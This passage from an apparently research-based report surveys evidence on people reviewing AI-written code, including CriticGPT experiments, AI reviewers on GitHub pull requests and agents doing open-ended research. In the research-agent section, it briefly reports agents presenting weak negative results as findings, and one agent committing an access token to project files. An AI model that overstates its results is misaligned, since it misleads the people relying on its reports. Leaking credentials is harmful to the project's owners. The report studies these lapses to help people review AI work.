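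Tufano and her co-authors recommend that people review the code themselves before they see the AI's comments. Experiments on other kinds of decisions support this advice. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises research in which people over-relied on an AI less often when they had to work on the problem before seeing its answer, though this took more effort. The AI's explanations could make people rely on it more, whether or not it was right.

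Developers may not like working in that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred getting an AI review up front to consulting an assistant on demand. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment measured developers' preferences and did not count the defects they found.

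### Reviewing code written by ChatGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI experiment in which people reviewed AI-written code with known bugs. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and to record what they had inserted. Other contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. The researchers compared these reviews with those of ordinary ChatGPT and of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained to criticise code.

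Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. The choice of bugs should have favoured the people, since the contractors who inserted them were asked to pick ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the contractors' short reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They also think some people could surely have beaten the models. The result applies to experienced contractors reading unfamiliar code, and a project's own maintainers might do better.

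In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, they wrote more comprehensive reviews than unaided contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They helped by removing false alarms, so the combined reviews contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than unaided contractors' reviews. The contractors thus made some errors of commission, passing on false reports that they probably would not have made themselves.

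CriticGPT's comments helped people cover more of the problems, but GPT-4's comments in the Tufano experiment did not help developers find more planted defects. One likely reason is that CriticGPT was better than the contractors it assisted, while GPT-4 found 42% of the planted defects and unaided developers found half. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of combining people and AI depends on which is better at the task. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments also differed in their participants, programs and scoring.

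McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw its comment agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without such comments, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating. CriticGPT probably drew attention to real faults that the first contractor had missed. However, the 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some contractors may have deferred to it.

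The programs in this experiment were short, and reviewers did not have to navigate a large codebase. People inserted the hardest bugs, so these may not resemble the mistakes that language models make. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. Its 2024 models are also now far behind the best ones.

### What newer AI reviewers find

A developer today would get a much better list from AI than ChatGPT could supply in 2024. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and named the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from a large company's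 private projects, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider system.

Yang and colleagues did not have people review the same changes, but the origins of the bugs allow a partial comparison. The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that were found only afterward. AI reviewers can therefore find many bugs that a project's normal process misses, and people can find some that the AI misses. Neither figure gives a detection rate for human reviewers, because the benchmark excludes bugs that nobody ever found. The benchmark also does not count false alarms.

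AI reviewers do much worse when nobody points them to a particular change. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents searched whole projects for bugs. The tests covered ten models, and the best configuration found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. The agents also found other real bugs, but maintainers had not chosen to fix most of them.

A current AI's review of a small program might be closer to Tufano and colleagues' complete list of defects than to ChatGPT's list, which contained about half of them. The developers in their study readily accepted correct comments, so a better AI should raise the share of defects that the developer and the AI find together. Most of that improvement would come from the AI, and the developer would mainly add defects the AI missed.

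### Whether people check AI-written code less carefully

Many programmers worry that reviewers approve AI code without checking it carefully because it looks polished. Spinellis argued this from general psychology. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) extends the argument to a proposed review system in which several AI agents pass work to each other. If an agent links a change to the wrong bug report and the programmer approves the link without checking it, later agents may summarise the change wrongly and choose an unsuitable reviewer. This is a plausible way for automation bias to cause harm, but the paper does not measure it.

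In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test part of this worry. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labeled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants, so any difference in how people read it should come from the label.

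Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages but about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a passage of 25 lines. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of the same size with and without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading. In interviews, though, many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The label also displayed the supposed prompt, which 14 participants used in their review, so some of the extra time may be due to the prompt rather than to distrust of AI.

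These results count against the idea that people skim code once they know an AI wrote it, but they don't show that people find more of its defects. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether participants found them. The experiment also can't show whether the polish of real AI code misleads readers, because all the code was human-written. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers who thought a patch was machine-generated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests, which would be risky if the same agent had written both.

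Observations of programmers using real AI output are less reassuring. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code took a user's identity from the incoming request, which let anyone edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were any further security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. All the participants were steering an AI rather than reviewing a finished change. The study also had no comparison group with human-written code, so they might have missed the same problems in a colleague's work.

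There is also some evidence of overconfidence. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who solved security-related tasks with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. They were judging code they had just written with help, and people may judge someone else's pull request differently.

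To test whether reviewers find fewer defects in AI-written code because it looks plausible, an experiment would need AI-written and human-written code with equally serious defects, and an authorship label that varies independently of who wrote the code. The OpenAI experiment had no human-written code for comparison, and the eye-tracking experiment varied only the label.

### The chance that a reviewer finds a defect

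In the net-value formula, d covers both finding a defect and getting it fixed, but the experiments measure only finding. They suggest that d is often well below 1, even when people know to look for errors. Professional developers found about half of the planted defects in small programs that required no special knowledge. Unaided teams of researchers found about a fifth of the known errors in unfamiliar research code, despite having most of a day. The participants and errors were too different for a strict comparison, but the results fit the idea that d falls as code becomes harder to understand.

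These figures may not carry over to a working team. A maintainer who knows the project should do better than someone new to it. But a reviewer whose last 20 changes were all sound may look less carefully than a participant in an experiment about finding errors.

For a team that already uses an AI reviewer, the relevant d is the chance that a person finds a defect the AI missed. Tufano and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted defects and the final reviews contained 50%, so people added about 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or about one in seven of the defects ChatGPT missed. This estimate could be far off because it compares an average with a median and comes from only 24 reviews. The reviewers also saw the AI's comments before they began, and they might have found more defects if they had read the code first.

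When d falls from one in two to one in seven, a change has to be 3.5 times as likely to contain a serious defect to justify the same review, assuming false alarms cost little.

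## Studies that compare routine tasks with judgement tasks

To show that people add less on easy tasks than on hard ones, a study has to compare the two, and few researchers have done this. The studies below compare closed decisions with open-ended work, software-rating tasks that need little context with ones that need a lot, programming puzzles with bug fixes, or the engineering in a research project with the choice of what to investigate. None of them had people review finished AI-written code on both routine and judgement tasks.

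Even where people add more on the harder task, complexity may not be the reason. There are three rival explanations:

- Complexity: the task leaves many choices open, and people choose better than the AI.
- Checkability: no machine can tell whether the result is right, so a person has to.
- Knowledge: the person knows something relevant that the AI doesn't.

The earlier definition of a complex judgement task includes all three because they often occur together, but they can occur separately. The late-fee change was a one-line edit, yet only the finance department knew which rule it wanted. A long mathematical proof may be very complex, but if someone writes it in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step.

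### Decisions and open-ended work

The broadest comparison of task types is the 2024 meta-analysis that Vaccaro and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It reports results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. The overall result was −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, this means people working with AI would score an average of 2.3 points below either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

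The supplement also compares the combination with the AI alone, which is closer to what a reviewer adds.

| Type of result | Number of results | Combination against the better of the two | Combination against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +1.07 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +2.20 |

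On decision tasks, where participants chose from a set of options or gave a number, combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. On creation tasks, where participants produced an open-ended response, the combinations did slightly better, but that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

The losses on decision tasks are hard to reconcile with the claim that people are useful mainly for their judgement. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. Yet on decision tasks the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. Where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person made the result worse by about half a standard deviation.

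A "decision task" in this sense differs from a complex judgement task. Telling fake hotel reviews from real ones is a decision task with two options and one correct answer, which the experimenters knew. A company choosing a software architecture has no fixed set of options, and nobody can look up the answer. Creation tasks can be fairly routine. Code review includes both types, because approving a change is a decision, while explaining how to redesign it is an open-ended response.

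In one of the creation experiments, which resembles the review of generated code, people could edit an AI's summaries of posts. Editing raised their quality from 4.7 to 5.5 out of 7, but people who wrote summaries themselves scored 5.8. The experiment therefore counts as a loss against the better baseline, people working alone, even though editing improved the AI's work.

The type of task may also have mattered less than whether people or the AI were better at it. On creation tasks, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.52 standard deviations and the AI alone by 1.07, which suggests that people were about half a standard deviation better than the AI. On decision tasks, the combination beat people by 0.65 and the AI by 0.22, so the AI was probably about 0.4 better. These estimates are rough because they come from subtracting averages. Vaccaro and her co-authors tested each factor in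 a separate regression, so they can't say how much of the difference between task types comes from whether people or the AI were better.

People's lead on creation tasks may since have shrunk. In their 2026 follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone still beat people on decision tasks, but people and AI performed about equally on creation tasks. The follow-up covers almost entirely different experiments, so it doesn't track the same tasks over time.

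Even a person who is less accurate than the AI overall can improve its work. In an experiment on assessing patients, physical therapists were right 75% of the time and an AI 87%. When the therapists gave the AI feedback on particular features of each patient, accuracy rose to 93%. In another experiment, an AI classified the images where it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The gains in these cases depended on whether the person could get right what the AI would get wrong.

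Both experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did so, and their average gain could be due to chance. In the follow-up, dividing the work was also associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

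### Software tasks that depend on context

Two experiments from 2024 or earlier compare tasks within software development. The models they used are now far behind the best ones, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments still show which kinds of task caused trouble.

In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could replace a person who labels code and related material for research. They took ten rating tasks from earlier studies and gave six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the human raters' guidelines, slightly reworded, along with a few worked examples. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, it can plausibly replace one of them.

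In one task, raters judged whether a variable's name fits its value. A variable called `name` that contains the number 2.5, for example, would confuse most programmers. Agreement averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.49 between a person and a model. Christoph Treude, one of the researchers, told Jones in *Reducing human effort in rating software* that a model could replace one human rater in seven of the ten tasks. He describes the suitable tasks as "low-context", with clear categories defined in advance.

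The models were unreliable on tasks that require a lot of context. In the main example, raters decided whether a code change had resolved a warning from a static analysis tool. People agreed closely on the answers, but the models did poorly, which Treude attributes to the need to understand the change, the project's history and the meaning of the warning. Of the ten tasks, this one is the most like code review, because the rater reads a change and judges whether it achieves its purpose.

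The split between low-context and high-context tasks differs from the split between routine and judgement tasks. Whether a code summary is accurate is partly a matter of opinion, and Ahmed and colleagues show a case in which three people answered "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Models could often replace a rater on subjective questions like this, but they failed on the warnings, where informed people mostly gave the same answer.

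These results don't show that a model could replace a code reviewer on low-context changes. A study with several raters can tolerate one poor rater, but many code changes have only one reviewer. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Treude warns that models may err consistently in one direction. He told Jones that some readers had wrongly taken the study as support for replacing people entirely. The finding that models fail on high-context tasks may be out of date, because the models tested worked from a prompt and could not explore a project as current coding agents do.

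Some newer models still perform better on some tasks than on others. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high performance across five tasks that involve working out and tracking what software must do. But they used GPT-5.5 for only two of the tasks and small open models for the other three, so some of the variation comes from differences between the models. They did not test whether human review improved the results.

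The other older experiment, *Rocks Coding, Not Development* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), compared two programming tasks directly. Its 109 participants were randomly assigned a task and asked either to solve two self-contained coding puzzles or to fix two real bugs in a small existing project. They worked with or without ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Nearly all were postgraduates at one university in Beijing, and all had at least a year of professional experience, mostly as interns.

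On the puzzles, participants with ChatGPT took an average of 37 minutes, compared with 45 for those without it. On the bugs, they took 34 minutes with ChatGPT and 36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. ChatGPT did not significantly affect solution quality on either task. Wang and colleagues compared the groups separately for each task, so finding a significant time saving only on the puzzles does not prove that the savings on the two tasks differ.

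The experiment measured how much ChatGPT helps a person, and no group had ChatGPT work alone. If ChatGPT helps less with bugs, a developer has more left to do, but that doesn't show that reviewing a finished bug fix is more valuable than reviewing a finished puzzle solution. The bug fixes were also small and local, and tests scored both tasks, so neither was a complex judgement task in the sense used here.

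Screen recordings partly show what the people contributed. Of the 25 participants who could use ChatGPT on the bugs, eight tried to hand it the whole job and never tried to understand the code. They often gave up or produced a very poor solution. Five others read the code themselves and asked ChatGPT only specific questions, and they often finished quickly. Those five tended to be good developers already, so their skill may explain both how they worked and how well they did.

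### Engineering and research judgement in 2026

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at two kinds of work within the same projects. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it is suited to.

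An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and rented processors for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the ideas too soon. They then presented weak negative results as findings.

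The engineering may still have needed review. The original authors graded research papers, and no maintainer judged whether the code was fit to merge. In one run, an agent put an access token, which works much like a password, into the project's files. A human reviewer or an automated scan for secrets could have caught this.

The rejections do not show that a human verdict was necessary either. Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. This reviewer also raised many of the faults that the experts later identified, such as the hand-picked traits in the study of personas. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the stricter reviewer was, because both papers were poor and it may reject every paper it sees.

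The AI reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to redesign the research. A person might have told them which objection mattered most, but the experts graded the papers only after the agents had finished, so nobody tested whether the agents would have made better use of an expert's advice.

A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. The study covers only two papers, and newer models may do better. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

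OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers far more tasks but gives less detail. It reports that in the six months before its publication in September, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed considerable steering, especially on more complex tasks.

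These interventions took place during the work, so they are not reviews. OpenAI also uses the estimated time a person would need as a stand-in for complexity, but longer tasks give people more opportunities to step in, so the intervention rate would rise with length even if longer tasks were no more complex. For example, if a person had an 11% chance of intervening in each hour's worth of work, the chance of at least one intervention would be 11% for a one-hour task and about 50% for a six-hour task (1 − 0.89⁶).

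OpenAI does not report how many of the tasks would have failed without help. It measured success with an AI classifier and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities. The figures therefore cover little of the work that most clearly calls for judgement.

### Testing the three explanations

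For each contrast, the table shows whether an explanation fits the observed difference.

| Contrast | Complexity | Checkability | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews | No clear difference | No clear difference | Fits |
| Resolved warnings and low-context ratings | Unclear | Does not fit | Fits |
| Bug fixes and coding puzzles | Fits weakly | Does not fit | Possible |
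| Research choices and engineering | Fits | Fits in part | Fits in part |
| Long and short research tasks | Length only | Unknown | Unknown |

The explanation that fits the widest range of results is how much the reviewers themselves know. The AI was equally accurate in the bird and hotel experiments, but people improved on it only with the birds, which they could identify well on their own. The therapists are an even clearer case, because their feedback on individual patients added useful information even though they were less accurate than the AI overall.

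This explanation is also the easiest to apply after the fact, since almost any useful correction can count as something the person knew. A proper test would give the AI the missing information and see whether the person's advantage disappears. Some advantages of this kind probably would disappear, since in the FrontierCode example a machine could apply the maintainer's rule about printing warnings once someone had written it down.

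Knowledge explains less about the rejected research papers. The original authors had spent months on the questions, but an AI reviewer without that experience found many of the same faults. The authors' experience may have helped them see which faults mattered most.

How easily the work can be checked does not explain the older software results well. The models did badly on the warning cases, even though running the analysis tool on the code before and after the change could have settled many of them. Tests could score both the bug fixes and the puzzles, but ChatGPT clearly saved time only on the puzzles. A coding agent would now use such checks to correct its own work, but the AI in these two experiments did not. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a reviewer adds once the checks have run.

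The research papers are the best evidence that complexity matters. The agents had access to the main criticisms and had more than half of their model budget left, but still did not find a better approach. An automated check that reports a problem is of limited use if the agent can't work out what to do about it. But the research questions were also harder to check than the engineering work and required more specialist knowledge, so the study can't isolate the effect of complexity.

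An experiment could separate three factors by varying one at a time as people review AI-written changes: how much the task leaves open, whether automated tests cover the doubtful behaviour, and whether the reviewer knows the project. The researchers would then compare the code before and after review. If project knowledge matters most, a maintainer should improve even a simple change that depends on an unwritten rule, while an experienced outsider should add little. If how much the task leaves open matters more, the outsider should also improve the open-ended changes.

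## How agents' pull requests are reviewed on GitHub

GitHub's public records show what happens to agents' changes in ordinary use, though they can't separate complexity, checkability and knowledge. Anyone can see who opened a pull request in an open-source project there, who commented on it and whether the project merged it. Researchers have used these records to study how often people review agents' changes, what AI reviewers contribute, and which kinds of change projects accept.

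### How the AIDev dataset identifies agents' work

Much of this research uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests. The expanded version, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), has 932,791 and ends on 1 August 2025, so it predates all of today's leading models. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like.

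GitHub does not reliably record whether a person or an AI wrote a change, so Li and colleagues looked for traces that each agent leaves. Devin has its own account. For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, they looked for branch names that begin with the agent's name. A branch is a separate copy of the code that holds a change before the merge. For Claude Code, they looked for a line that lists Claude as a co-author.

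This method misses agents' code that developers submit as their own. It can also pick up human work, since anyone can give a branch a name that starts with "codex/". In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) built a separate collection and set aside 38% of their 4.56 million candidates, nearly all because the branch name was the only sign of an agent. Many of those probably did come from agents, but the doubt matters for AIDev because Codex supplies 65% of its curated subset.

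### Who comments on agents' changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted comments on all the agents' pull requests in the curated subset. They then compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, using AIDev's sample of human pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) lists 6,618 pull requests in that sample. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of these pull requests, about one in six, after finding that bots or AI agents had created them.

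| Who commented | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | Human pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People commented on only 16% of agents' pull requests across the whole subset. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, they commented on 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore seems to depend more on which projects agents work in than on any reluctance to review AI code. Li and colleagues originally drew the human sample only from projects with at least 500 stars, which may have more people available to review.

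Comments from agents alone are not an independent check. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million pull requests written by agents up to April 2026, of which 8.8% had a review from a recognisable AI reviewer. In 84% of those cases, at least one reviewer was the same product that had written the change. Such a reviewer may miss the same problems the writer missed, although one product can use different models for writing and reviewing.

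AI review of agents' code is growing quickly. In the same collection, the number of agents' pull requests with an AI review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to around 80,000 in the third. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research that found automated review had overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents.

### What a comment shows about review

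A comment from a person does not prove that the person evaluated the code. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests in the shared projects were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Some of these instructions follow from a review, because a person who finds a fault in an agent's change will often tell the agent to fix it. Others, such as a request to run the tests again, can be written without reading the code.

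The remaining comments are also mixed. Duma and colleagues sorted comments with text-matching rules and classed as "human review" everything that was not a command to an agent or another automated tool. The category includes detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They had tried to separate substantive comments from routine ones, but the people labelling the comments disagreed too often.

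Even with this generous definition, agents' pull requests got less direct human feedback. In the shared projects, they averaged 0.43 "human review" comments each, compared with 0.74 for human pull requests. People were about equally likely to join the discussion on either kind, but agents' pull requests got fewer human comments that could count as evaluation.

A lack of comments is just as hard to interpret. A maintainer may have read every line, found nothing wrong and merged the change without writing anything. The developer who instructed the agent may also have checked the code before opening the pull request. Or nobody may have read the change. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after 176 human-written ones in the previous three years. That is about 55 a day, so it is unlikely that anyone read each one carefully.

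The number of pull requests that appear unreviewed also depends on which records researchers count. GitHub separately stores general discussion, comments on particular lines and formal verdicts such as "approve". Duma and colleagues analysed 39,122 comments on agents' pull requests, exactly the number of discussion comments Li and colleagues list for the curated subset. AIDev also contains 19,450 comments on particular lines and 28,875 verdicts, which Duma and colleagues apparently did not count. If so, some of the 61% of pull requests with "no review" had a formal approval or detailed comments on the code.

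*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used the same subset and found no review comments on 90.6% of pull requests. Its averages imply about 19,300 comments in total, so it seems to have counted only comments on particular lines of code. The two studies' figures of 61% and 91% therefore probably describe different records, and neither is the share of changes that nobody read.

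The figure for "agents only" has a similar weakness. Duma and colleagues labeled each of the 39,122 comments as written by a person or an agent, so their agent group probably includes ordinary bots, such as those that report test coverage. If such a bot was the only commenter, the pull request would count as reviewed by an agent.

### Suggestions from AI and human reviewers

In a study of 300 projects, Zhong and colleagues found that conversations started by a human reviewer averaged 1.76 rounds when a person had written the code and about 1.97 rounds, 11.8% more, when an agent had. The difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The study compared 6,519 conversations about agents' code with 116,874 about human code.

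Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human code led to a related change after the person's opening comments, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. The gap arises mostly because about two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued past the opening comments. Of those that stopped there, roughly half led to a change, close to the rate for human code.

Projects adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people, but each group produced roughly 14,500 adopted suggestions. Developers had to sort through about 88,000 suggestions from AI and 26,000 from people, so the AI suggestions took more attention for about the same number of accepted edits.

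Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that had received a reply but were not adopted, to see why developers rejected them. Of these, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code. In 24.0% of cases, the developer made a different fix, so the AI may have pointed to a real problem. Another 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled. These cases may not be typical, because at least 85% of conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

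Adopted AI suggestions also changed the code differently. Zhong and colleagues measured files before and after 5,518 adopted AI suggestions and 3,467 human ones. They used 111 measures, nine of which differed significantly. Two of these are easy to interpret:

- **Code size.** An adopted AI suggestion added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for a human suggestion.
- **Complexity.** Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, rose by an average of 0.044 per AI suggestion and fell by 0.063 per human suggestion.

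These effects are tiny for a single suggestion. At these rates, 1,000 adopted suggestions from AI reviewers would add about 240 lines and 44 paths, while 1,000 from people would add about 90 lines and remove 63 paths. More paths can make code harder to maintain, but they can also make it safer. For example, a check for missing data adds a path and may prevent a crash. The study did not measure defects, and the suggestions came from different projects and pull requests, so it can't show that AI suggestions made the software worse.

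An older laboratory test found that AI reviewers could damage correct code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash short Python programs to judge and, if necessary, correct. The models proposed faulty replacements for up to 24.8% of correct programs when they had no description of what the program should do, and for between 10% and 14% when they had one.

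In the same test, false alarms did not always lead to faulty edits. GPT-4o labelled 58% of the correct reference solutions as incorrect even when given the description, but its rewrites broke only about 10% of them. Both models are now well out of date, and they could not run the code or explore a project as current AI reviewers can. The result still shows a risk of letting an AI reviewer edit code without checks, but its error rates should not be applied to current tools.

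### Speed and quality in 1.02 million reviews

In a larger study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, the same group (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined whether projects review changes faster or better after they start using AI reviewers. They analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects between May 2022 and February 2026. People wrote many of these changes, so the study is about AI reviewers in general, not specifically about agents' code.

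The researchers split each project's history into three periods. In the first, no generative AI took part in review. The second began when a language model first commented on a pull request, and the third began when an AI agent first did. Unlike the earlier language-model reviewers, agents can look up other parts of the project and run tools before they comment.

Speed was the number of days from opening a pull request to the decision, divided by the size of the change in thousands of lines. For quality, the researchers looked for six warning signs, known as review smells:

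- The decision took more than two days.
- One reviewer handled at least half of the author's pull requests.
- The change was longer than 500 lines.
- Reviewers asked for changes more than three times.
- The description was empty or lacked context, such as a link to the issue.
- Nobody except the author took part.

The projects fell into three groups according to how they adopted AI reviewers. The table compares the period before AI review with the period after agents joined.

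| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines, before and after | Pull requests with a warning sign, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 to 6.0 | 83.8% to 85.8% |
| Early, with language models | 22% | 5.4 to 5.3 | 83.6% to 88.0% |
| Quickly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 to 5.9 | 81.0% to 83.5% |

Reviews became significantly faster in the projects that adopted AI gradually or waited for agents. Warning signs became significantly more common only among the early adopters, and no group improved on this measure.

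Part of the apparent gain in speed may come from how the study measures it, in days per 1,000 lines. A 100-line change that takes one day scores 10, while a 1,000-line change that takes two days scores 2. In the two groups that became faster, reviews involving agents were more likely to cover changes of more than 500 lines. But some of the gain is probably real, because in those groups, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were less likely to take more than two days.

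The quality measure has a more serious flaw. Most of the difference between human-only reviews and those involving agents comes from one warning sign, reliance on the same reviewer, which applied to 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving agents. An AI tool that reviews every pull request will always meet this definition, because it only requires one reviewer to handle more than half of an author's work. Relying on one human colleague can narrow the range of views, and relying on one AI model might too, but the study does not show that these projects missed more defects.

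In 75% to 95% of the faster reviews, those that agents started or that involved several agents, an agent summarised the change and a person then added one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. This person approved a bug fix without having seen the bug, though a short comment can also follow a careful reading. Records that count such an approval as human review show little about what the person checked.

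In projects that adopted AI gradually, early language-model reviewers were twice as likely to take part in maintenance chores as in other changes. Agents later took part more often in new features and in refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. Teams were therefore using AI reviewers on work that often needs design judgement, though the study doesn't show how well the AI handled it.

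### Acceptance by type of change

If human judgement matters little for routine changes, we would expect projects to accept a larger share of agents' routine work than of their other work. Rahman and colleagues compared acceptance rates across types of change in AIDev's curated subset, where a language model had assigned each pull request's type from its title and description. The combined rates below weight each agent by the number of pull requests it submitted.

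| Type of change | Pull requests | All five agents | Codex | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 3,887 | 84% | 92% | 61% | 71% |
| New features | 14,450 | 71% | 81% | 38% | 54% |
| Bug fixes | 8,106 | 65% | 82% | 42% | 43% |
| Performance | 340 | 55% | 68% | 27% | 35% |

The top and bottom of the table loosely fit the claim. Documentation changes usually can't break a program, and many are easy to read. Whether a performance change is worthwhile depends on how people use the software and whether the gain justifies the added complexity. However, documentation is not routine in the sense defined earlier. A machine often can't check whether an explanation is accurate or useful, but it can measure at least part of the result of a performance change.

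Combined acceptance rates for features and fixes can mislead because they depend on the mix of agents. Projects accepted 71% of features and 65% of fixes overall, but only Devin did clearly worse on fixes than on features. Projects accepted fixes slightly more often than features from Codex, Copilot and Cursor, and equally often from Claude Code. The combined rate for fixes is lower partly because Copilot, whose changes projects often turned down, submitted a larger share of fixes than Codex did.

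Acceptance rates often differed more between agents than between types of change. For example, projects accepted Codex's performance changes more often than Copilot's documentation changes. A label such as "bug fix" is also a poor guide to how much judgement a change needs, since it could apply to both the late-fee case from earlier and the correction of a misspelled variable name.

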